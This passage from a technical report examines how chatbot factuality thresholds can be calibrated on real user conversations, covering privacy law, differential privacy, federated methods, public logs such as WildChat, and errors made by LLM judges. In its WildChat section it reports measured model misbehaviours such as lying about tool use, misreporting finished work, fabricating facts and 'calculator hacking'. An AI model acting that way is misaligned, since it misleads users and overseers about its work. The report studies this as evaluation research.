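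- **Erasure.** People can ask it to delete their data, with exceptions.

Using chatbot logs to check whether the chatbot answers correctly is close to the purpose for which people asked their questions. Google's notice for European users explicitly lists improving Gemini's responses "for safety and accuracy" among its legitimate interests. This legal basis doesn't require consent, but Google must weigh its interests against those of users.

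The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, given suitable safeguards. To keep companies from stretching this exception, the European Data Protection Board, where national privacy regulators agree common rules, lists six factors for recognising genuine research in its guidelines (EDPB, 2026). A company whose project doesn't meet all six has to justify calling it research. A published study like that of Williams and colleagues is probably easier to justify as research than routine threshold-setting for a product.

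Health questions are harder to use because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. A developer who oversamples questions about drug doses is collecting sensitive data on purpose and would probably need explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

The EU may loosen these rules. Member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the text would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI systems, though users could still object. The new exception for sensitive data would cover only what ends up in training data incidentally, so it wouldn't help a developer who seeks out drug-dose questions. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

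The proposal could make outside audits easier. Under the member states' text, records with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a third party who can't identify the people behind them. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the definition of personal data would not change. Regulators have moved in a similar direction. They adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, announced in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The commentator digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the guidelines for judging anonymity in context but finds them too burdensome in practice. Chat logs are a difficult case under any such test because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in the text itself.

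### Removing identifiers

The usual safeguard is to strip names and other identifying details before anyone tests or labels a conversation. OpenAI did this automatically in its simulation study. It also offers a model called Privacy Filter, which looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates, web links and account numbers. According to egoistai's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, the model finds 98.08 percent of these details on a standard benchmark. At that rate, if the misses were independent, about 92 of every 1,000 conversations with five such details would keep at least one.

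Removal also changes the questions. "How many days are there between 3 March and 19 May?" cannot be answered without the dates, and a request to summarise a web page fails without the link. Requests for biographies, which much factuality research relies on, depend on a name. A model might respond to the altered prompts by asking for the missing detail. That response counts as a success under a factuality bound, so the calibration set would make the system look more accurate than it is.

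A developer can replace personal details in the logs with invented ones, but this may change the correct answer. If a filter replaces "Leeds" with "Lyon", a question about property tax falls under another country's law. Leaving out the affected prompts avoids this problem but creates a gap in the sample.

The developer can measure how stripping prompts changes the model's confidence scores without showing anyone the originals. Software inside the live service can run the model on both versions of each prompt and report only the differences in scores. As with replayed prompts, similar scores wouldn't prove that the answers are equally accurate. Repeating the comparison requires the original prompts, so it is impossible for an outside reviewer who receives only the stripped versions, or for anyone once the developer deletes the originals.

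### Thresholds with differential privacy

A published threshold can reveal something about the calibration data because it is one person's score. *Private Prediction Sets* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) prevents this with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what a procedure releases. A procedure is ε-differentially private if removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy, since the factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

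Their procedure sorts the calibration scores into m bins and picks a bin edge as the threshold at random, strongly favouring edges near the desired rank. Because the random choice may land too low, they aim higher than the ordinary method does. The share of calibration scores that should lie at or below the threshold becomes

(n + 1)(1 − α) / (n(1 − γα)) + (2 / (εn)) · log(m / (γα))

The second term pays for the randomness. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets aside a small part of the error allowance for an unlucky draw, and the developer can choose it to make the total as small as possible. With 100 bins and a 10 percent error target, the formula gives:

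| Calibration answers | ε | Ordinary method aims for | Private method aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.1% | More than 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.0% | 92.4% |

With 10,000 answers and ε = 1, privacy has almost no effect on the threshold. With 1,000 answers and ε = 0.1, the required quantile exceeds 100%, so the procedure targets the highest score, and a factuality filter would then delete almost every claim. The effect depends on n × ε, where n is the number of labelled answers, so a developer who wants ten times as much privacy (one-tenth the ε) needs ten times as many labelled answers. The effect is largest when small groups, such as people asking about drug doses, have their own thresholds.

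The protection applies to each record rather than each person. If one user contributes 40 answers, the factor for that user is e^(40ε), which is no real protection at ε = 1. Keeping one message per user solves this. Reusing the same answers also weakens the protection. Under the standard accounting, twelve monthly thresholds from one calibration set, each at ε = 1, add up to ε = 12.

*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) introduces a private method that can use the same data to fit a model and calibrate it. This reduces the data needed when the developer is also training the model. It helps less with a finished language model, unless the developer needs part of the labelled sample to tune the confidence score.

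With either method, the calibration set still lacks conversations from people who opted out. Both methods protect the released result, but the developer still stores the conversations and labellers still read them. The randomness also makes auditing harder. To confirm that a threshold came from the stated procedure, a reviewer would need the scores and the record of the random draw, which the method is meant to keep private.

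### Sharing scores instead of conversations

In federated conformal prediction, each organisation keeps its own labelled conversations and shares only its scores, or a compressed summary of them. A central server combines these into one threshold. For K organisations with N cases in total, *FedCF* (2025) sets the threshold to the score at rank ⌈(N + K)(1 − α)⌉.

The resulting guarantee covers a mixture of traffic in which each organisation's weight is proportional to its number of calibration cases plus one. If a bank contributes 900 labelled answers, a hospital 90 and a law firm 10, the threshold for a 10 percent error bound is the 903rd smallest of the 1,000 scores, and the law firm's weight is 11/1,003, or about 1.1 percent. Every answer the law firm received could be wrong without breaking the bound. If the three organisations send equal numbers of questions to the chatbot, the guarantee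 doesn't cover their actual traffic. Each should therefore contribute cases in proportion to its use, or have its own threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much the organisations can safely share. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) treats even individual scores as too sensitive to send. Compressed summaries reveal less but only approximate the threshold. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to correct the guarantee for this error, and an error of one percentage point in rank reduces coverage by roughly one point. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (2023) limits sharing the most. Each participant sends a single number, its local threshold at a chosen rank, and the server picks from these.

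For a chatbot, labelling takes the most work. A score can't be used until someone has judged the answer, so the hospital needs staff who can check medical claims, and the law firm needs lawyers. If the hospital's labellers are stricter than the bank's, the combined threshold mixes two definitions of an error. A careless or dishonest participant could also send false scores, a problem that the "Byzantine-robust" methods address.

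An outside reviewer can recompute the threshold from the scores but can't tell whether an organisation labelled its answers correctly or chose easy questions. To find out, the reviewer would have to visit each organisation before it deleted its records.

### Aggregate summaries of traffic

A developer can count topics without letting analysts read conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. Analysts see each group's description and size. Clio leaves out groups with too few people, since a description of a small group could reveal who is in it.

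Such counts may include people whom a sample can't. Google states that its Gemini settings don't control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Anthropic reserves the right to anonymise or de-identify data for research or statistics. If a company's terms and the law allow it to count the topics of opted-out users, it could supply the mix used in the earlier calculation, which lowered the worst case for overall error from 37 percent to an estimate of 12.4 percent.

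Topic counts don't show whether the answers were correct, so the estimate still assumes that the model's error rate on, say, legal questions is the same for opted-out users as for everyone else. The summaries also drop rare topics, such as unusual diseases. If the dropped topics made up 5 percent of the unseen traffic, errors on them could raise the overall error rate by as much as 1.5 percentage points.

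A reviewer who sees only the published groups can't check whether the language model sorted conversations correctly. The company could let the reviewer run the grouping again with a different model, but only while the conversations exist.

### Calibrating in the customer's own environment

Businesses that refuse to let a provider keep their conversations could still let the provider's software examine them in place. OpenAI and Anthropic are building such systems to detect misuse. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies because only Anthropic required retention. Anthropic has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the logs in a cloud account that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks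 run on the customer's content and OpenAI receives only the type of any problem they find.

The design would suit calibration, although neither company presents its system as a calibration tool. The software could sample the customer's logs and regenerate the answers as described earlier. The customer's employees would label the answers, and only the threshold would leave the customer's premises. A bank, for example, would get a guarantee about its own questions, which is more useful to it than an average over the provider's other customers.

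However, every customer needs its own labels. A hundred customers with 1,000 answers each would have to label 100,000 answers, while a shared threshold might need only 1,000 in total. Small firms may not have enough traffic or staff to do this. Both systems serve businesses, so neither covers temporary chats on personal accounts.

Hardware can let outsiders check some of this. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses confidential computing, which runs software in a sealed part of a processor, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. With these tools, a reviewer could confirm that the customer ran the agreed sampling program, but not that the customer gave it all the logs or labelled the answers carefully.

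### After the records are gone

OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors do, and deletion makes the difference permanent. A developer can prepare for it by keeping a file with little personal content:

- the number of conversations that each exclusion removed
- the rule and random seed that selected the sample
- the score and label of every sampled answer
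- the model version and settings

A reviewer can use this file to recompute the threshold years later and work out how wide the range for unseen traffic should be, but not to find a wrong label or a question that no real user would ask. A developer could add a digital fingerprint of each conversation, but this only shows that a surviving copy is unaltered. If the contract lets the provider keep conversations for 30 days, someone independent has to relabel part of the sample within that time.

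Deletions can also bias a threshold if the developer recalculates it from the remaining data. With 1,000 answers and a 10 percent target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, and 99 scores lie above it. Suppose users later delete 50 of those 99 conversations, perhaps because the hardest questions were also the most personal. The same rule applied to the remaining 950 answers selects the 856th smallest score. On the original mix of questions, that threshold would let through errors about 14.5 percent of the time. Deletions unrelated to the scores would not cause this bias, but the developer can't assume they are unrelated. It is safer to keep the original threshold until a fresh sample is ready, provided that the model, its settings and the traffic haven't changed.

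## Public chat logs as a substitute for private ones

Outside reviewers who can't see a company's chat logs, or who start work after the company has deleted them, can use conversations that people agreed to publish. The best-known collection is WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which uses WildChat, describes it as probably the best public dataset of its kind, but not a representative sample of ChatGPT users.

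### How WildChat attracted its users

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. Visitors needed no account but had to consent twice, the second time specifically to publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

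Zhao and colleagues think that most people who took up this offer probably had ties to the IT industry, and that others followed links on Reddit. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would avoid making on a site that required registration. Automatic classifiers flagged over 10 percent of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In a sample of English conversations, users asked for help with writing in 62 percent of opening messages and for factual information in only 6 percent.

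About 59 percent of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. The chatbots had no web search or other tools. *Search Arena* (2025), a smaller public collection, contains 24,000 conversations with models that could search the web.

The later edition of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, needs more care than the first release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that 39 percent of this edition consists of repeated templates. One template, which tells the model to play a character called Zexy in a game's chat group, accounts for over 6 percent. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from this edition would contain about 390 templated ones, many presumably sent by scripts.

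Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with private traffic from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using only conversations from before the worst of the scripted activity. By the end of summer 2024, the two differed widely in what people wanted:

| Purpose of the conversation | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information for a task | 19.2% | 11.3% |
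| Writing or editing text | 11.6% | 55.3% |

The gap in the last row means the total variation distance between the two mixes is at least 0.44. With a 10 percent error target, a bound based on that distance would allow more than half of the answers to be wrong.

The difference could affect a factuality threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that only answers to lookups can contain a false claim. On WildChat's mix, a threshold that allows false claims in 10 percent of all answers allows them in about 60 percent of lookup answers (10 / 16.6). On Copilot's mix, the same error rate among lookups would put false claims in about 30 percent of all answers. The real difference would be smaller, because other kinds of answer contain errors too.

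Copilot use does not fully represent use of other chatbots. Copilot is part of a search engine, so it probably receives more lookups than ChatGPT, where writing is among the most common uses. But Hicke and Tomlinson also found that even people who rarely used WildChat resembled Copilot's most active users, with many requests about programming and creative writing and few about shopping or travel. They conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI.

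### Other public logs

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the other large collection from this period, has a similar bias. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023 from a website where people could try models and compare them. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models, and the largest share of topics concerned software. The log may also contain questions copied from MMLU, so part of it could be the kind of benchmark that a user log is supposed to replace.

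LMSYS-Chat-1M also has no timestamps, user identifiers or sampling settings, as *RAW* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse requests, points out. A developer therefore can't keep one message per person or test a threshold on messages from later weeks. WildChat allows both because it has timestamps and hashed IP addresses, though an IP address identifies a person only roughly.

Newer collections avoid some of these problems but select people in other ways. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through shared links. These people were using the ordinary products, and most didn't know researchers would study their conversations. But people presumably share a conversation because it is useful, funny or alarming. The mix also varies by product. Requests for information made up 63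 percent of user messages on Perplexity and 34 percent on ChatGPT, so a log from one would be a poor calibration set for the other.

Researchers who pay participants don't have to rely on people volunteering their conversations. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people to bring two tasks of their own to a chatbot, with ten minutes for each. The conversations had a median of eight messages, counting both sides, compared with two in WildChat. The format may explain some of the extra length, since participants had time to fill and had to write down their thoughts as they went.

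Public logs of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, come almost entirely from programming. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published their logs. They warn that these early adopters may differ from other users. They also calculate that the average success score, 73 out of 100 in the logged sessions, would fall to 66 if developers had abandoned 10 percent of all sessions without logging them and each of those deserved a zero.

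Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *AgentLogs* by collecting every session they could find on GitHub's public pages, including failed ones. Their log has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories. It doesn't cover private repositories or agents running on a developer's own computer, and GitHub's Copilot accounts for 98.8 percent of the recorded runs. A company whose agent handles invoices would learn little from either log about the requests that agent will receive.

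### How well WildChat predicts private traffic

WildChat could still be useful despite the differences in topic, because a model could fail at similar rates on different conversations. OpenAI could check this because it has both the public log and the private one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 conversations at random from the original WildChat. As in Deployment Simulation, they regenerated the last answer in each conversation, using five models: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

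GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with those from ChatGPT, which they estimated from about 200,000 or more conversations per model. The sample was far from typical of current use. About 67 percent of the conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello.

Even so, the rates on WildChat were informative. Their correlation with production rates was 0.65, so they account for about 42 percent of the variation. For 95 percent of the forecasts, the production rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the forecast. If the forecast from WildChat is that a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 answers, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 220.

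WildChat could also expose a failure that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate on WildChat and in deployment, although much older models wrote the earlier answers in the WildChat conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, once by WildChat rates and once by production rates. The two rankings agreed only in part, with an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

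Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, than in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this gap. It can't be typical, because the six make up almost a third of the categories and 95 percent of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. The six also include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, so WildChat is weakest on the evidence that matters most for a factuality guarantee.

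An outside reviewer would probably do worse than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through the same safety systems as live traffic, which outsiders may be unable to reproduce, and let the grader read the model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't read that reasoning, the average error on the misaligned-behaviour categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

### Why the published figures differ

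Williams and colleagues report the same line of work with smaller errors. The two publications cover different sets of models and, in one comparison, use different private prompts:

| | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Private prompts used for comparison | From the tested model's own deployment | From recent deployments before the tested model's release |
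| Errors with WildChat | 1.86 times as large as with private prompts | 2.44-fold on average, against 1.75-fold with private prompts |
| Agreement on which model is worse | Average rank correlation of 0.57 | Correct for 63.9% of pairs |
| Average error on misaligned behaviour, with and without the model's reasoning | 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold | 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. The choice of private prompts also matters. A model's own prompts become available only after its release, so they set a stricter standard than a developer could meet when forecasting. The relevant comparison for a developer choosing between WildChat and last month's logs is 2.44 with 1.75.

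Private logs gave better forecasts than WildChat, but by a smaller margin than WildChat's age might suggest. Most WildChat conversations were at least two years older than the deployments they helped to predict. The margin was smaller partly because the forecasts from private prompts also had errors, many of which came from unfaithful replay.

### What a factor of three means for a 10 percent bound

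An error of about threefold still allows some useful conclusions. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers and fabricated facts in 322. If both estimates were wrong by a factor of three in the directions that narrow the gap, the true rates would be about 11 and 107, and fabrication would still be more common.

Comparing two models is harder because their rates often differ by less than a factor of three. The comparison can still be correct if WildChat distorts both models' rates in the same way. The result of 63.9 percent suggests that this happens often enough to do better than chance, but a reviewer would still get more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

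A calibrated bound needs much more accuracy. If an auditor sets a threshold on WildChat for a 10 percent error rate, and the rate on private traffic may differ by a factor of three, the private rate could be from 3.3 to 30 percent. To keep it below 10 percent in the worst case, the auditor would have to aim for 3.3 percent on WildChat, or 0.9 percent if the factor were 11. The rank rule can produce a threshold for 0.9 percent from as few as 109 labelled answers, but a factuality filter would probably have to delete many more true claims to reach that rate.

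Even that margin wouldn't restore the conformal guarantee, whose proof assumes exchangeability. The margin is based on how far forecasts of other failures missed in the past, and one in twenty of those forecasts missed by more than a factor of 11.

The factor may be considerably smaller for common factual errors, however, because OpenAI's study measured mostly rare behaviours, whose estimated rates vary more by chance. A behaviour with a true rate of 3.7 per 100,000 answers would appear between one and eight times in about 96 percent of samples of 100,000, so chance alone could make an estimate almost four times too low. For an error that occurs in 10 percent of answers, a sample of the same size would give an estimate accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

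Rare misbehaviour may also depend more on the mix of conversations than ordinary factual mistakes do. Help with extremism, for instance, requires a user who asks for it, so its rate could triple if three times as many people asked. Factual mistakes occur on many topics, so their rate is less likely to multiply when the mix changes. In the invented chatbot example, a drastic change in the mix raised the error rate from 9.6 to 17.4 percent, a factor of 1.8, which would still break a promised limit of 10 percent.

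Neither publication measures how often a model makes honest mistakes, because the category for fabricated facts excludes them. To find the factor for these mistakes, OpenAI would have to label the factual accuracy of answers to both WildChat and private prompts.

### The case for checking public logs against private ones

Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to compare public, consented logs such as WildChat with their own traffic and publish only the comparison. They don't propose WildChat as a replacement for private data. With the published comparison, governments and independent researchers could use the public logs knowing roughly how wrong the results might be, and no company would have to release private conversations. Everyone could also test different companies' models on the same prompts.

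A company could calibrate a threshold on a public chat log, apply it to a labelled sample of its own traffic, and publish both error rates. The company would gain little, since it could calibrate on the labelled private sample directly. But a reviewer could recheck the threshold, labels and error rate from the public log even after the company had deleted its private logs.

Developers also train models on public chat logs, which can make the logs less reliable for calibration. The first WildChat paper, for example, describes training a model on WildChat. A model may answer conversations it was trained on better than new ones, so a threshold set on those answers could be too lenient for users' conversations. A public calibration log would therefore need fresh conversations regularly, and each new edition would need its own check.

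So far, the evidence comes from one provider. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it's unclear whether it predicts other companies' models equally well. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses artificial conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings could reflect the models' general quality, and they had no production rates from the other companies to compare with, since only those companies can supply them.

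## Labelling answers to real questions

A sample of real prompts, public or private, can't be used to set a threshold until the answers have been marked. Curated question sets come with references to mark against, but marking by hand is still expensive, so Cherian and colleagues had a language model check the claims in the biographies they used. For their medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether the reference answers supported them.

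User prompts, which rarely have a reference, fall into roughly four kinds, shown here with invented examples and invented counts for a sample of 1,000:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Who could mark the answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference answer exists | "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" | Anyone with the reference | 150 |
| An expert could judge | "Can I take ibuprofen with these tablets?" | A pharmacist | 300 |
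| The answer depends on private facts | "Was my manager allowed to refuse my leave?" | Someone who has seen the contract | 150 |
| No factual answer | "Make this email sound warmer" | Nobody needs to | 400 |

A developer who keeps only prompts with a reference answer gets a guarantee for 15 percent of this traffic. Hiring experts extends it to 45 percent, or 450 prompts. Suppose 10 percent of the answers to those prompts, or 45, are wrong. The 150 answers that depend on private facts could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate over the 600 factual prompts lies between 7.5 and 32.5 percent. A labeller can narrow that range by checking the general claims in those 150 answers, such as claims about leave under employment law, but cannot check whether the claims fit the user's contract.

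The developer has to report which prompts the labellers left out and the rule they used. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used an existing classifier to pick 253 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot prompts. A threshold calibrated on prompts selected this way applies only to prompts the classifier would accept, so the live system would have to run the same classifier.

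### Who can supply the labels

The four main sources of labels differ in cost, in their access to private text and in the errors they tend to make:

| Source | Cost | Access to the conversation | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | High | Must read it | Disagreement on borderline claims |
| Contractors | Lower per hour, but they need time to search | Must read it | Missed errors in confident answers |
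| LLM judge with web search | Cents per answer | Can run inside the service, though its searches may reveal private details | Mistakes it shares with the answering model |
| Users | Almost none | Already have it | Few ratings, and errors they don't notice |

If an expert needs 15 minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 250 hours. An LLM judge, a language model that labels answers as correct or incorrect, is far cheaper. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports a cost of US$16 per 1,000 questions with GPT-5.4 and US$32 with GPT-5.5. Both judges matched human labels about 91 percent of the time. Checking open-ended answers against the web would cost more because the judge has to search for evidence on every claim.

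Human annotators also make mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human and AI annotators on pairs of long factual answers. AI annotators with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels more often than the humans. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as possible reasons, and cites earlier evidence that an assertive tone changes how many errors people perceive. But the AI annotators' results depended heavily on their instructions. With GPT-4o and no tools, changing the prompt and the way the output was read raised agreement from 63 to 78 percent.

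User feedback costs almost nothing and comes from people who know their own circumstances. But someone who asks when a tower opened usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell if the date is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users notice 40 of the errors, and they report four of those. A developer who treated every unreported answer as correct would measure an error rate of 0.4 percent instead of 10 percent. Asking a random sample of users to rate the answers they receive would raise the number of reports, but not the number of errors users notice. Reports still help developers find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

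### How often LLM judges agree with people

Several recent papers checked LLM judges' labels for factual claims in long answers against people's labels. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biography claims that gpt-5-nano had also labelled. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested gpt-5.6-luna on biographies in three languages. Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. OpenAI tested the grader behind its error rates on ChatGPT prompts.

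| Judge and claims | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: 200 biography claims | 76.5% and 77.0% | 73.0% |
| *Truth in Contrast*: 109 English biography claims | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| *Truth in Contrast*: 71 German claims | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| *Truth in Contrast*: 71 Hindi claims | 83.1% | 100% |
| Amatya and colleagues: 300 claims from biographies and general instructions | 84% (with the annotators' consensus) | 78% |
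| OpenAI: claims in answers to ChatGPT prompts | 75% | Not reported |

Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-5-nano performs on par with individual student annotators. With 200 claims, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the model's small lead over the students may be due to chance. More importantly, the students disagreed with each other on 54 of the 200 claims, so matching them is weak evidence that the labels are right. The German and Hindi figures also need caution, because the annotators spoke neither language and read translations by another OpenAI model.

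OpenAI's grader agreed with people 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, so some of the disagreements were the people's mistakes.

The choice of annotator can change how accurate a judge appears. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges' labels with those of two annotators, who mostly labelled different claims. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims; Gemini-3 Flash missed none of them and GPT-5.2 missed one. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

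Labels also depend on the evidence a judge consults. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search results with the subject's Wikipedia article, the share of biography claims that VeriScore counted as supported fell by about 20 points for models that answered at length. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. VeriScore gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one, so a guarantee based on its labels covers whether the chosen source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

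Splitting answers into claims adds more noise. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, and the two annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 sampled items weren't claims.

### What missed errors do to the bound

An overall agreement rate hides the distinction that matters most for a threshold, between missed errors and false alarms. Let θ be the true share of faulty answers, s the share of faulty answers that the judge catches, and f the share of correct answers that it wrongly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation, here in different notation, between θ and the share p that the judge rejects:

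p = θs + (1 − θ)f

If the judge misses 30 percent of faulty answers and rejects no correct ones, s is 0.7 and f is 0. A measured error rate of 10 percent then means a true rate of 10 / 0.7 = 14.3 percent, so a model can exceed a 10 percent limit while appearing to meet it. This judge would still agree with a perfect labeller on 95.7 percent of answers, well above most of the agreement rates in the table. If it also rejected 5 percent of correct answers, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of only 7.7 percent.

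A miss rate of 30 percent is plausible. For claims on which both annotators agreed, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was right about 97 percent of those it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected. Their sample contained similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, but most claims in a good model's answers are true. If VeriScore accepted 90 percent of the claims in such answers and kept the same accuracy on each verdict, it would wrongly accept 2.7 percent of all claims and correctly reject 6.5 percent. It would therefore miss 29 percent of the unsupported claims. Its false alarms would roughly cancel these misses in the overall rate of unsupported claims, but they would occur in different answers.

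Conformal prediction doesn't detect labelling errors. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that the standard guarantee holds for the labels in the calibration set, whether or not they are correct. In the Eiffel Tower example, the false claim about the height set the answer's lowest safe threshold at 0.63. If the judge had missed that claim, the answer's threshold would have been zero. Enough such misses lower the threshold used for all users.

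If a judge never marks a correct answer wrong and is known to miss 30 percent of errors, a developer could keep the true error rate at 10 percent by aiming for 7 percent on the judge's labels. But the miss rate has to hold for the errors that pass the filter, which are the ones the answering model was most confident about. A judge trained on similar text may accept the same false answers as correct. If it missed half of the errors that pass, a measured error rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 20 percent.

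Small choices in setting up a judge can also make its errors one-sided. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that read marked examples, then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one question set and 15.6 on another, although the answers hadn't changed. An equal skew towards rejections had no comparable effect. The study used only one answering model and one judge, but a skew towards acceptances can easily arise. If 90 percent of a chatbot's answers are correct, examples drawn at random from its traffic will mostly be acceptances. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over several draws.

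### Counting doubtful answers as wrong

One remedy is to make the labels strict. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds if no calibration label marks an unacceptable answer as acceptable. It still holds if some acceptable answers are labelled unacceptable, because those errors can only raise the measured loss above the true loss. Any threshold that keeps the measured loss under the target therefore keeps the true loss under it too.

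Chen and colleagues make gpt-5-nano's labels more conservative by telling it to label a claim false if the reference is ambiguous. That doesn't meet the condition, which applies to every label, so a judge that is usually too strict still fails if it occasionally accepts a false claim. VeriScore is right about 97 percent of the claims it accepts, but if its mistakes were independent, an answer with eight accepted claims would have a 22 percent chance of containing an unsupported one.

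Strict labels also mean that users get fewer correct answers. Suppose labellers can't tell whether 15 percent of a chatbot's answers are correct, and count them as wrong. If those answers are spread evenly over all levels of confidence, a system that abstains to keep wrong answers to 10 percent of all questions could answer at most two-thirds of questions, even if every other answer were correct.

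*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of why models ignore evidence they have found, first used exact matching to grade whatever answers it could. An LLM judge then reviewed the rest, but it could only pass answers, and it had to support every finding with a word-for-word quotation that software verified. People decided all the adverse findings that needed judgement. They also graded a fixed 5 percent of cases that the judge never saw, and blindly regraded a random tenth of the judge's passes until 300 had been checked without an error.

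This design suits calibration because wrong passes are the errors that make a threshold too lenient. If 300 randomly chosen passes contain no mistakes, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of wrong passes is about 1 percent. The procedure still takes a lot of work, and the study involved grading 4,108 answers by hand.

### Correcting for a known amount of noise

Researchers have also studied the effect of wrong calibration labels, mostly with classifiers that choose from a fixed list. In that setting, wrong labels often make the method too cautious. If a labeller calls a picture of a cat a lorry, a good classifier gives "lorry" a low probability, so the case gets a high score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that coverage of the true label survives in several such idealised settings. *Conformalized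 Credal Set Predictors* (2024) cautions that the tendency towards larger sets is no formal guarantee without a bound on the noise.

When the amount of noise is known, a developer can correct for it. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a simple model in which a label is replaced, with probability β, by one drawn at random from all k labels. If C is the coverage of the true labels at some threshold, and the answer sets contain m labels on average, the coverage of the noisy labels is

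(1 − β)C + βm/k

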